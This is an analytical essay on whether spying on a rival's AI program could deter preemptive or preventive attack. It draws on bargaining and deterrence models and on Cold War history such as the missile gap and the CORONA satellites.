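# Intelligence access to rival AI programs as a safeguard against preemptive attack

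## What is the argument that spying on a rival's AI program keeps the peace?

States have long spied on each other's weapons programs, and they have the same motives to spy on artificial intelligence (AI) programs. A few writers on AI security argue that this spying may help prevent war, though most treat it as a harm and ask how to stop it. A government that can see how far a rival's AI program has come, and what the rival plans to do with it, may have less cause to panic and attack. If a country shuts out every spy, its rival can no longer see what it is doing and may prepare for the worst.

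The rivals are nearly always the United States and China. In each country, a handful of frontier developers do the relevant work. These are the companies or state bodies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and DeepSeek in China. The most valuable thing a spy could take from a frontier developer is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without repeating the training. A spy might also take something less valuable, such as an internal test result or a memo on what the government wants the model for. A state has covert access if it gets either kind of information secretly and without consent, through agents, interception or intrusion into computers. Overt observation is watching that the other side knows about, for instance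 by satellite.

### Why a state might fear a rival's lead

The fear is mostly about future artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across a wide range of tasks, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them at nearly all cognitive work. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist Karl Mueller lists what advocates expect AGI to give a state. The list includes military and cyber power that other states cannot resist, defenses that hold even against a large nuclear strike, explosive economic growth, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics.

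Strategists call the extreme case a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that this would require a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match a gradual rise with their own projects or intervene before it finished. The system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence. Today, the United States might win an all-out war with China but will not risk losing a major city to do it. A country whose missiles no longer posed that risk would lose its main protection.

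James Fearon, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, thinks this very unlikely. An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles while the defender added more decoys. The operation would involve thousands of uncertain steps, with no realistic way to rehearse it. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also doubts that AGI would automatically bring dominance. Yet it urges the US government to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. People who doubt the payoff can therefore still plan for the attack, which fits Mueller's view that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AGI than on what AGI can do.

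An attack born of this fear could be preemptive or preventive, and writers on AI often blur the two. A state attacks preemptively when it believes the other side is about to strike, and preventively when it expects the other side to be much stronger later. "First strike" covers both. Preemptive war may be lawful, but preventive war, as Mueller notes, usually is not. Most of the AI scenarios are preventive, with a state bombing, hacking or sabotaging data centers, chip plants or power supplies before the rival's program succeeds. Katzke and Futerman call such strikes "preemptive" because they would come before superintelligence exists, but by the standard definitions they are preventive. The attacker need not be the side that is behind. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the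 advantages of AGI for themselves as well as to deny them to others.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes a spiral that could lead to preemptive attack. Each government expects its rival to attack once the rival suspects a breakthrough is near, so each has a motive to attack first.

### The argument in five premises

The claim that spying prevents such attacks usually appears in only a few sentences, with steps missing. With the missing steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

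1. A state that cannot see a rival's AI program must estimate how far the program has come and what the rival means to do with it.
2. When the stakes are high, the state estimates badly or engages in worst-case planning, which means acting as if the most dangerous possibility that the evidence allows were true.
3. The worst case can justify a first strike.
4. Espionage replaces the estimate with knowledge.
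5. That knowledge is usually less alarming than the fear it replaces.

If all five hold, a state with good spies inside a rival's program is less likely to strike first, and the rival makes itself less safe by throwing them out.

Sarah Kreps, in her own chapter of the same 2025 volume, gives the most direct support for the opening steps. She argues that missiles and their deployments leave visible signs, while progress in AI sits in datasets, private code and computing clusters, where outsiders struggle to judge it. Modern War Institute's *An algorithmic loosening of the atomic screw* likewise questions the common assumption that great powers will know when a rival nears superintelligence. Kreps then draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis's idea that states unable to tell defensive measures from offensive ones assume the worst, at which point striking sooner can look rational. But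 instead of espionage, she wants published evaluations, visible computing footprints and disclosures about models, enough for other governments to follow progress without seeing the full designs.

The argument works only if intelligence errors lean toward alarm, because bad estimates do not by themselves lead to war. AI Frontiers describes two hypothetical errors by US analysts. In one, they see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service. That mistake could start a war. In the other, they miss a powerful new model design altogether, which would leave their government wrongly calm. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, the Spanish listing of a paper on the geopolitical risks of an AGI race, allows that uncertainty might either make the pressure for preventive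 action especially strong or deter leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear to them. Theories of why states strike first bear on premises 2 and 3, as do the cases in which leaders had to decide without good intelligence.

Premise 4 concerns what spying can reveal, and most of the evidence for or against it comes from the Cold War. Satellites and the agreed observation flights of Open Skies provide evidence on whether looking at a rival's forces settles doubts about their strength. Human spies provide evidence on the harder question of whether spying can reveal a rival's intentions. This distinction matters a good deal for AI too, because a state with a copy of a rival's weights can run the model and measure what it does, but can't learn from the weights what the rival's leaders plan to do with it. So the sources open to a spy inside an AI program, and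 what each reveals, bear on both premises 1 and 4.

People who make the argument tend not to state the remaining premise, premise 5, but the conclusion does not follow without it. A spy may report that the rival really is months from a decisive advantage. Suppose, for illustration, that a government will strike if it puts the chance that its rival is close to such an advantage above 40 percent, and that the true chance is 10 percent. A government that plans for the worst and acts as though the chance were 60 percent will strike if it has no intelligence. A perfect spy would reduce its chance of striking to 10 percent, because it would strike only if the danger were real. A calmer government that correctly puts the chance at 10 percent would never strike without intelligence, but the same spy would raise its chance of striking to 10 percent.

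In this toy example, espionage prevents war only when a state is already afraid enough to attack, and it can cause a war when the state is less afraid. A historical test would therefore compare cases in which good intelligence on a weapons program held back an attack with cases in which it prompted one or showed the attacker where to aim. Studies of how knowing a competitor's progress changes behavior in a race test a related question, whether a state that learns it is behind calms down or takes more risks.

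### Where the argument appears

*The Manhattan Trap* comes closest to stating the argument formally, as a dilemma. In it, Katzke and Futerman criticize the idea that the United States should race to superintelligence with a crash program like the one that built the atomic bomb. They grant the assumptions behind the race, that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this, and then ask how China or Russia would respond to an American project. Either country could launch a limited cyber, conventional or even tactical nuclear attack on data centers and chip plants, or it could steal the research and the model weights. If espionage works, the adversaries may keep pace and the race gains the United States little. If it fails, the project may provoke military intervention.

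Katzke and Futerman present theft as something a rival might do "instead of" attacking, but they do not recommend espionage as a safeguard. They treat successful espionage as one more reason why racing defeats itself. Their reasoning also fits the five premises rather badly. The rival that steals holds back because it has kept up, not because it is better informed. The rival that attacks is not ignorant either, since Katzke and Futerman expect energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers' activity to reveal that the United States is close, however well it guards the weights. They also name three conditions under which a state could race without much risk of war: the rival has not grasped what superintelligence means, the rival thinks it can win, or the state successfully deceives the rival. If deception can avert an attack, a rival is sometimes less dangerous when it is ignorant,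 whereas in premises 2 and 3, ignorance is the danger.

A purer version of the argument comes from an online discussion of *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a forum post on the Soviet spies in the American atomic bomb program. The post itself leans against spying, arguing that spies shrink the leader's lead and increase enmity between competitors, so people concerned about AI safety may want to oppose espionage whoever benefits. One commenter objected that a leader can relax and spend on safety only if it knows that it leads. With secrecy and no effective spying, the commenter reasoned, nobody knows who leads, so the cautious assumption is that the rival is at least level. A state that assumes this will spend as little on safety as it can justify and will start to consider "outside the game" actions, which the commenter had earlier said include nuclear attack and conventional war. The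 comment covers premises 1 to 3 and implies the fourth.

A good reply to the commenter was that secrecy about techniques differs from secrecy about achievements. In a race where everyone guards methods but the general level of each project is public, states can compare positions without spies. The commenter then asked how anyone would arrange honest and credible disclosure of those levels. A government has obvious reasons to doubt what a rival announces about itself. This objection holds regardless of whether spies, satellites or inspectors would best provide credible information.

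Another forum commenter suggested that if the United States and China both leak or spy enough, the result might be "a kind of uneasy balance (and transparency)", not exactly stable, but enough to keep either side from a decisive lead. The comment appears under *Contain and verify*, a post by a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, who argues that reaching AGI first would not end the competition because the United States would still need to confirm that China had stopped trying. The commenter added that widespread leaking might even make formal verification easier to accept, because states with few secrets left have less to lose from inspectors. The comment raises these possibilities without working out a mechanism, and it groups balance with transparency, two effects that need to be considered separately.

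### Informing a rival and strengthening it

Espionage can change what a rival believes about the other side's AI program and what the rival itself is able to do. A rival that obtains a leaked test score learns something about the other side's progress but gains almost no capability. A stolen training technique may make the rival a good deal more capable while revealing little about how close the victim is to its goal. Stolen weights provide both information and capability, which is probably why discussions of AI espionage so often conflate the two.

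Some arguments that sound like the one in the five premises depend only on theft strengthening the side that steals. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that if a loser can steal the winner's weights, the winner does not stay ahead for long, so winning is worth less and losing hurts less. Better security gives both sides more to gain and lose, and so more incentive to race. Jordan makes a similar argument in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*. If anyone can steal any model, nobody gains a strategic advantage by paying to train one, but if theft is impossible, the first to reach AGI could dominate everyone else. Mueller describes how China might follow a "fast follower" strategy, in which it lets the Americans get to AGI first, steals the results and counts on putting them to better use. An attack on American developers would then damage the work that China hoped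 to copy. None of this reasoning depends on fear or misjudgment, so it would hold just as well if every government knew exactly where the others stood.

If access to a rival's AI program keeps the peace by strengthening the side that gains it, only theft or deliberate sharing will work, and either one spreads the most dangerous capabilities. If informing that side is enough, a government could in principle be reassured by much less than the weights, and a developer could lock its models away while leaving its general progress visible. The two effects can also work against each other. Mueller warns that transparency and shared technology may reduce a rival's suspicion and hostility while adding to its capacity to attack. A developer that discovers an intruder will have trouble telling which effect the intruder was after because, as AI Frontiers observes, only a fine line separates spying to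 monitor a rival from stealing to overtake it.

Whether spying mainly informs a state or helps it catch up also depends on who is spying. A state that is well ahead has little capability to gain from its rival's secrets, so its spying serves almost entirely to inform it. A state that is behind can also use what it learns about the leader's work to catch up. CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first, so either country would have this motive if it were behind.

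The five premises cover only the information a state gains by spying on its rival. If the state refrains from attacking because stolen model weights have made it strong enough to feel safe, that is evidence for the value of parity, but it doesn't support the claim that knowledge calms fear. A covert copy of the rival's best model is hard to classify, because the state learns what the model can do by running it, and if it can run the model, it can also use it.

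## Why might ignorance of a rival's strength lead a state to strike first?

The argument for spying, apart from any strength a state gains from its rival's secrets, depends on the idea that ignorance can push a government into war. American strategists worked out much of the theory in the late 1950s, when they feared that the United States and the Soviet Union might fall into a nuclear war that neither wanted. Political scientists have since added theories about bargaining, shifts in power and hidden weapons programs, which differ on how useful better information would be.

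### The fear of being struck first

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) describes a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but the householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to shoot, or because he thinks the burglar expects him to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack, and asked whether it could lead two rational governments into war as each suspicion added to the last.

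His first model suggests that it can't, as long as each government knows how dangerous the other is. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. Each side has some chance, P, of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality, an accident or a hidden preference for war. Both sides know both chances. A government can expect (1 − P) × 1 + P × (−0.5), or 1 − 1.5P, if it waits, and (1 − P) × 0.5 if it attacks.

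Waiting is better as long as P is below 0.5. If both chances are 0.2, both governments hold back, each knows the other will, and reasoning further about each other's beliefs changes nothing. If both are 0.8, both attack. If only one government's chance is above 0.5, the other attacks in self-defense, and the first, knowing this, attacks too. In this model, suspicion never gradually increases a small danger.

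Suspicion can lead a state to strike first when its government must rely on imperfect warning. A government watching for bombers has to decide how much evidence it needs before it launches its own. Requiring too little risks starting a war over a seagull, while requiring too much risks missing a real attack. A government that grows more afraid will usually accept weaker evidence, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard. Depending on how strongly each government reacts to the other, the danger either settles at a higher level or keeps rising.

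Schelling concluded that, since a rival's false alarm could destroy your country, you may want your rival to have a better warning system, and the richer side might even pay for it. He compared the two governments to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the shared vault; if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him. By the same reasoning, he argued that a government that isn't planning a surprise attack should want its enemy to see that "through his own eyes." This is probably the closest that classic deterrence theory comes to an argument for letting a rival's spies in.

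But Schelling didn't think a rival should see everything. Hurricane winds once grounded a very large part of the American B-36 bomber fleet, then the country's main means of retaliation. An enemy who knows only that such things happen is much less dangerous than one who knows that the bombers can't fly today. Better warning doesn't always make war less likely either, because some improvements lead a government to accept more false alarms to catch more real attacks.

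### How sure a government must be before it strikes

In Schelling's model, fear also justifies an attack once the odds of danger exceed the loss from attacking wrongly divided by the loss from wrongly holding back. Suppose a strike on a rival's AI program always works but brings the government a loss of 30, while a hostile breakthrough by the rival would bring a loss of 100. An unnecessary strike loses 30, and wrongly holding back loses 70 more than striking would have. The government should therefore strike once the odds of a breakthrough exceed 30 to 70, a probability of 0.3. At that probability, the expected loss from waiting (0.3 times 100) equals the loss from striking.

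A government that correctly puts the chance of a hostile breakthrough at 0.4 would lose 40 on average by waiting, so without intelligence it always strikes. With perfect intelligence, it strikes only when the breakthrough is coming, which is 40 percent of the time.

A government that correctly puts the chance of a rival breakthrough at 0.2 faces an expected loss of only 20 from waiting, so without intelligence it never strikes. With perfect intelligence, it strikes 20 percent of the time. Now suppose its spies are right 80 percent of the time, whether or not there is a breakthrough. They raise a correct alarm in 0.2 × 0.8 = 16 percent of cases and a false alarm in 0.8 × 0.2 = 16 percent. An alarm therefore means a 50 percent chance of a breakthrough, well above the 30 percent threshold for striking. The government strikes 32 percent of the time, and half of those strikes are mistakes. After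 an all-clear, the chance of a breakthrough is 0.04 ÷ 0.68, or about 6 percent, so it waits.

| Chance of a hostile breakthrough | Intelligence | How often the government strikes | How often it strikes by mistake | Average cost to the government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | 100% | 60% | 30 |
| 0.4 | Right 80% of the time | 44% | 12% | 21.2 |
| 0.4 | Perfect | 40% | 0% | 12 |
| 0.2 | None | 0% | 0% | 20 |
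| 0.2 | Right 80% of the time | 32% | 16% | 13.6 |
| 0.2 | Perfect | 20% | 0% | 6 |

As in the earlier toy example, information makes a strike less likely only if the government would have struck without it. Poor intelligence may not change either government's decision. If the spies were right only 60 percent of the time, an all-clear would lower the more frightened government's estimate from 40 to about 31 percent, and it would still strike. An alarm would raise the calmer government's estimate from 20 to about 27 percent, and it would still wait.

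As the last column shows, better intelligence lowers both governments' average losses, including those of the government it leads into war. Governments therefore have a self-interested reason to spy on their rivals, whether or not spying makes them less likely to attack.

These numbers also cast doubt on premise 5, that what a spy learns is usually less alarming than the fear it replaces. Spying lowers a government's estimate of the danger on average only if that estimate was too high to begin with, and both governments in the table estimate the danger correctly. For the calmer government with the 80 percent signal, 32 percent of reports raise the estimate to 50 percent and 68 percent lower it to about 6 percent, which averages out to the original 20 percent. Most of the reports are reassuring, but the alarming ones change the estimate more.

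### Secrets as an obstacle to bargaining

Ignorance can also cause a war when nobody is especially afraid. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, an influential 1995 article, James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things both sides value. Two states that knew how a war would probably end could divide what they disputed to match that outcome and avoid the destruction. Fearon argued that rational states fail to do this for two main reasons. They may have private information about their own strength and resolve and reasons to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep the bargain.

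A simplified version of the bargaining model in *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) shows how private information can lead to war. Suppose a government is bargaining with a rival state over something worth 100, and a war would destroy a fifth of it. The rival has an 80 percent chance of winning if it is strong and a 40 percent chance if it is weak. A strong rival therefore expects 0.8 × 80 = 64 from a war, and a weak one expects 0.4 × 80 = 32. The government doesn't know which it faces and thinks the two are equally likely.

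The government could offer 64, which either a weak or a strong rival would accept, and keep 36. Or it could offer 32, which a weak rival would accept, leaving the government with 68, but a strong rival would fight, leaving the government with an expected 0.2 × 80 = 16. The lower offer is worth 42 on average, so the government makes it, and half the time the result is war. If the government knew the rival's strength, it would offer 32 to a weak rival or 64 to a strong one, and there would be no war.

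The rival can't solve this by announcing its strength, because a weak rival would also claim to be strong to get 64 instead of 32. A spy might do better by finding evidence that the rival didn't choose to show, which is the best theoretical reason to value espionage over official disclosure. But the war in this example comes from underestimating the rival, so good intelligence prevents it by making the government more worried. Premises 2 and 3 describe the reverse route from ignorance to war.

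Private information alone can't explain why some states fight, because states that stay at peace are uncertain about each other too, as Gartzke (1999) points out in *War Is in the Error Term*. Powell adds that learning more about an adversary sometimes makes war more likely, as it did for Britain in the 1930s. Britain was at first deeply unsure how much Hitler wanted, and made a series of concessions to try to satisfy him. After Germany occupied what remained of Czechoslovakia, British leaders grew more confident that he wanted more than they were willing to concede. A few days before Britain went to war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that if Hitler really wanted land in the East, he could see no way of accommodating him.

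### When both sides know everything and still fight

Fearon's other reason for war is the commitment problem, a state's inability to promise credibly that it will not exploit strength it is about to gain. Powell studies it by assuming that neither side has any secrets. Suppose two states divide something worth 100 a year. A war would settle the division for good but permanently destroy a fifth of the yearly value. The stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war today, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 80 = 56 a year to it. Next year its rival's chance of winning will rise from 30 to 60 percent. The rival can then demand 0.6 × 80 = 48 a year, leaving the declining state with 52.

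If the declining state cares enough about the long run, it will attack now, because fighting now yields 56 a year and waiting yields 52. The rival would promise to leave it 57, since the rival would still keep 43 a year, far more than the 24 it could expect from fighting today. But both states know that once the rival is stronger, it could get 48 by threatening to fight. If the rival's chance of winning were going to rise only to 50 percent, it would demand 40, leaving the declining state 60, and there would be no war. For patient states, Powell's condition for war is that the rise in the rival's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the value that survives a war, exceeds the share that the war destroys. The product is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 in the first case, which exceeds 0.2, and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 in the second, which does not.

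Spying would not prevent a war caused by a commitment problem, because the declining state already knows how strong its rival will become and attacks for that reason. This problem matters for AI because the feared shift in power is very large and fast. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to a race for superintelligence and argues that the commitment problem in particular creates a significant risk of war before one state achieves it.

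States have to guess how power will shift, and this may hold them back from attacking. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause wars in this model, but fewer than in models where states can foresee the shift. So a government may stay at peace partly because it doesn't know how far it is about to fall behind, and information from a well-placed spy could make it more likely to attack.

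### Hidden programs and the meaning of silence

A rival that knows others are watching may decide not to build a weapon at all. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large, rapid shifts in power come from a state's own military investments rather than from economic growth that happens regardless. Their model predicts peace when everyone can see those investments perfectly, because each state knows that starting to arm would bring a preventive war. When a state can arm in secret, it may be tempted to finish before anyone notices, and its adversaries, knowing this, may attack without conclusive evidence.

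A small game shows why some of these attacks hit innocent states. As before, the government loses 30 if it strikes and 100 if the rival achieves a hostile breakthrough. In this game, the rival spends 20 to build a secret program and gains 50 from it if the government doesn't strike. A strike hurts the rival equally whether or not it has a program. The rival would always build if the government never struck, but would have no reason to build if the government always struck, which would make the strikes pointless. In the stable outcome, the rival builds 30 percent of the time, which leaves the government indifferent between striking and waiting. The government strikes 60 percent of the time, so the rival's expected gain from building is 0.4 × 50 = 20, just enough to cover its spending. Since the government can't tell whether the rival has a program, 70 percent of its strikes hit a rival that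 built nothing.

If the government could observe the rival perfectly, it would strike any program the rival started. The rival would therefore gain nothing by building, and there would be neither a program nor a war. Transparency is far more useful here than in the table above, where it could only help the government tell real threats from false ones.

But peace in this game comes from fear of attack, so the rival must know that others can see what it is doing. Covert access it never suspects can't deter it. The rival must also be willing to give up the program, which is doubtful for AI. Companies develop AI largely for commercial reasons, so its progress is partly military investment and partly economic growth, which Debs and Monteiro treat separately.

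States usually know something about a rival's program, but not everything. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model an observer that gets occasional, imperfect news of a nuclear program and waits to attack until the program seems close to success. The program has an early stage and an advanced stage. News that it is still in the early stage resets the observer's fear to zero. In the version of the model most relevant here, news that it has reached the advanced stage leads to an immediate attack. Between reports, the observer has to estimate how far the program has probably come.

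The longer a rival goes without producing a weapon, the more likely an observer should think it is that the rival's program is advanced. Suppose that in each period an early-stage program has a 20 percent chance of advancing, and an advanced program has a 10 percent chance of producing a weapon, which everyone would notice. The observer should put the chance that the program is advanced at 18 percent after one period without a weapon, 32 percent after two, and 43 percent after three. An observer that attacks at 40 percent would therefore attack after the third period without having seen anything alarming. Bas and Coe note that such a war may be "mistaken", since the program could still be in its early stage.

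In this model, news is equally likely to arrive at either stage, so the estimate rises during silence only because the program has had more time to advance, not because silence suggests the rival is hiding something. A reassuring look inside therefore goes out of date, and sooner when the program moves faster. If the chance of advancing were 50 percent instead of 20, a single silent period would bring the observer's estimate to 47 percent. This favors lasting access to an AI program over a single theft of its secrets, since a copy of last year's model may reveal little about this year's.

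Bas and Coe argue that good monitoring may encourage proliferation. One plausible reason is that a confident observer can let a program run longer before attacking. In Debs and Monteiro's model, however, perfect transparency prevents arming.

The observer's beliefs also affect whether the two sides can reach a deal. In a separate theory of nonproliferation agreements, Bas and Coe find that deals are most likely when a program is rudimentary or when others believe it is close to success, and less likely in between. The observer can back a late deal with a credible threat of immediate attack, but it must also offer more. A state that expects a better offer later will refuse an early one and keep building. News that a program is nearly finished may therefore lead to either an agreement or an attack.

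### Why information does more against preemptive attack

Spies and sensors can help a government that fears an imminent attack find out whether its rival's forces are preparing to strike, because the evidence already exists. Schelling observes that a state planning a surprise attack has every reason to disguise it. But when two states are about to fight by mistake, he says, both have a strong interest in conveying the truth, if they can do so believably and in time.

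Intelligence access helps most when there is crisis stability, meaning that neither side would gain by striking first, but one side doubts it. Access can't create that stability. Powell shows that a large advantage from striking first causes war in the same way as a coming shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first. If war would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, peace between patient states breaks down when striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Above that threshold, both sides can have reason to attack even with perfect information about each other.

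Preventive attacks are harder to avert with information because the attacker fears what the rival will do later. Suppose the 40 percent chance of a hostile breakthrough in the earlier example combines an 80 percent chance that the rival's program succeeds with a 50 percent chance that the rival would then use its advantage aggressively. A spy who can perfectly predict whether the program will succeed, but knows nothing about how the rival would use its advantage, will report failure 20 percent of the time, and the government will not strike. The other 80 percent of the time, the spy will report success, which raises the chance of a hostile breakthrough to 50 percent, and the government will strike. Perfect knowledge of the program therefore reduces the chance of a strike only from 100 percent to 80 percent. If the government also knew how the rival would act, the chance would fall to 40 percent.

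Intelligence makes the calmer government more likely to strike. If its 20 percent estimate is the product of a 40 percent chance that the rival succeeds and the same 50 percent chance of aggression, it would never strike without intelligence. With the same spy, it strikes 40 percent of the time, and half of those strikes hit a rival that would never have used its advantage.

Even if a spy learned what a rival's leaders currently intend, which is possible in principle, that might not predict what the rival will do later. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure countries that fear its AI, gives two reasons. The first, the power shift problem, is that a government's behavior today may be a poor guide to how it would behave once AI had freed it from most outside constraints. The second, "type shift", is that its aims may change, because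 new leaders take office or because the old ones grow more aggressive as dominance comes within reach. In that case, even the leaders don't yet know what their country will do, so a spy can't find out.

Information can still delay a preventive attack by showing that a program is further from success than the other side feared, giving the two governments time to negotiate. But once success looks likely, the fear will ease only if the rival's future conduct becomes less threatening. In the example, if the rival could cut the chance of aggression from 50 to 25 percent, the danger would stay below the 30 percent threshold even after a spy confirmed that the program would succeed.

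Patell and Guest think this kind of partial reassurance may be feasible, since a rival doesn't need certainty to decide against war. They suggest measures that would penalize a broken promise or remove the option of aggression. But the penalty would have to outweigh the gains from dominance. Otherwise, an aggressive government could make the promise, wait until it was strong enough, and break it.

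## Did reconnaissance satellites make the Cold War safer?

In the 1950s, American leaders knew very little about Soviet forces, and some of them wanted to attack before those forces grew. By the autumn of 1961, they had satellite photographs and had cut their estimate of the Soviet long-range missile force by about 90 percent. This case is the most direct test of whether seeing a rival's weapons calms a frightened government. It is complicated, however, because the same photographs helped American planners choose targets.

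### From guesswork to photographs

*Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023), a history of the early spy satellites, reports that after the Second World War the newest American maps of some Soviet regions dated from Tsarist times. The United States sent in agents with forged papers, lost most of them to the Soviet security police, and gave up in 1954. Analysts fell back on German wartime aerial photographs and former Nazi intelligence officers. The Air Force floated 516 camera balloons over the Soviet Union and got useful pictures from 34.

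Without good intelligence on the Soviet Union, American leaders feared an attack. In October 1950 the CIA warned President Truman that Moscow was preparing for "major hostilities", and Truman's journals indicate that he seriously considered a first strike. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the nuclear bombers, also urged that one be considered. Premises 2 and 3 of the argument for spying describe this fear well, but neither Truman nor his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, attacked.

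The first big scare was about bombers. In the JFK Library's panel discussion *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, the historian Tim Naftali recalled that Soviet pilots at a 1955 air show flew the same planes past the crowd repeatedly, and Western attachés counted them as new planes each time. Another panelist, the journalist Fred Kaplan, said that analysts came to expect 500 Soviet long-range bombers by 1961, against about 100 American ones. From 1956 the CIA had the U-2, a plane that could cross the Soviet Union above the reach of Soviet fighters. It photographed the major bomber airfields, and analysts looking for the new M-4 bomber found none. CIA economists separately worked out that Soviet factories couldn't be building anything close to the expected number.

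This did not reassure most analysts, who took it for granted that Moscow wanted to be able to disarm the United States in a surprise attack. Kaplan explained that they reasoned that if Moscow wasn't building the bombers, it must be building missiles. In December 1957, soon after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, American intelligence estimated that Moscow could have 500 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961, the same figure as for the bombers. The Americans would have only a few dozen. People called the difference the missile gap, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on it in 1960.

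The U-2 couldn't settle the matter. Every flight violated Soviet airspace, so Eisenhower allowed none in 1958 and very few in 1959. He also kept the program secret, even from members of Congress, so they couldn't check the CIA's more comforting figures and often didn't believe them. On May 1, 1960, Soviet air defenses shot down a U-2 that was looking for missile sites, and Eisenhower never approved another flight over the Soviet Union.

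The CIA's own post-mortem, *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), which Howard Stoertz had drafted in 1968, explains how the estimates went so wrong. American sensors covered the Soviet test range well, and analysts were confident that they caught nearly every successful launch. They knew roughly the missile's range and accuracy, but almost nothing about how many the factories were making or where the army was deploying them. Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's estimates, wrote in early 1961 that the evidence on numbers was so poor that his staff "would prefer to pass over it completely". They gave numbers anyway because the missile was the gravest threat the country faced and defense planners needed a figure.

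Stoertz also records the analysts' rule that a lack of firm evidence of missiles in the field could not count as evidence that there were none. This worst-case planning wasn't foolish, because the Soviet Union was enormous and the analysts could not monitor most of the places where missiles might have been. Their mistake was to assume that Moscow was doing what they would have done in its place, which was to build fast while American bomber bases were still easy to destroy.

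On February 7, 1958, Eisenhower approved CORONA, a CIA satellite program to photograph the Soviet Union from orbit and return the film to Earth in a capsule, according to the National Security Archive. The alternative, an Air Force system that would scan the film on board and transmit the pictures, looked likely to take too long. A plane had to catch each CORONA capsule in midair as it parachuted down. The first twelve missions failed. The thirteenth, in August 1960, returned a capsule without pictures, and the fourteenth, about a week later, returned photographs of the Soviet Union.

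The missile estimates show that the figure took about a year to collapse after those first photographs, although Muszyński-Sulima writes that it took a month. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that the first success reduced the range of uncertainty without settling the question.

| Date of US estimate | Soviet ICBM force in 1961 | Forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force view of 1961 | Air Force forecast for mid-1963 |
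|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 500 | – | – | – |
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 | 185 | 640 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | – | – | – |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 | About 50 | About 250 |

The February 1960 figures count missiles on launchers and come from *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, an estimate published in the State Department's historical series. Within months, officials called the June figure "probably too high" in a memo that the State Department has also published, and admitted that estimates within the government ranged from "a few" to 125. According to Kaplan, the real number in 1961 was four.

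The State Department's September 1961 estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, shows how much analysts still relied on judgment to interpret the pictures. They believed they had good coverage of only a little more than half the area where ICBMs were most likely to be. But they could give more weight than before to an absence of missiles, because they now knew what a Soviet missile site looked like. They also had an explanation for the small Soviet force. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers, so Moscow had apparently decided in about 1958 to build only a few and wait for a better model.

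But the same analysts confirmed that the Soviet Union had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them aimed at Europe. Their earlier estimate had been nearly the same, but now they were sure of it. They still believed that Soviet leaders wanted several hundred ICBMs and could add 100 or more launchers a year from about 1963.

Kaplan says that CIA analysts were slow to accept the low figures partly because of what they implied about Soviet aims. A government planning to disarm the United States in 1961 would have built the missiles to do it. Pictures of bare ground were therefore evidence about Soviet intentions as well as strength. The evidence about intentions was weak, however, because analysts could explain the low figures by saying that the Soviets were waiting for a better missile, and so keep their old view of what Moscow wanted.

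In the longer run, that old view was partly right. According to the CIA's post-mortem, American intelligence could keep an accurate count of current and near-term Soviet launchers from 1961. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* says that projections in the 1960s tended to be too low because analysts did not grasp how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the American missile force. Satellites had ended errors about what the Soviets already had, but forecasts could still be wrong in either direction.

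### Why each side put up with the other's satellites

In 1955 Eisenhower proposed Open Skies, a plan for agreed observation flights, but the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev turned it down. Two years later Sputnik passed over the United States several times without permission. Muszyński-Sulima argues that this set the precedent Eisenhower needed, since the Soviet Union could hardly claim afterward that its airspace extended into orbit.

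At the United Nations in the early 1960s, Soviet diplomats objected to spying from space. They dropped the complaint once their own satellites were returning pictures. Each government now stood to lose intelligence if the other began shooting satellites down, and each could see it would have trouble hiding from them anyway.

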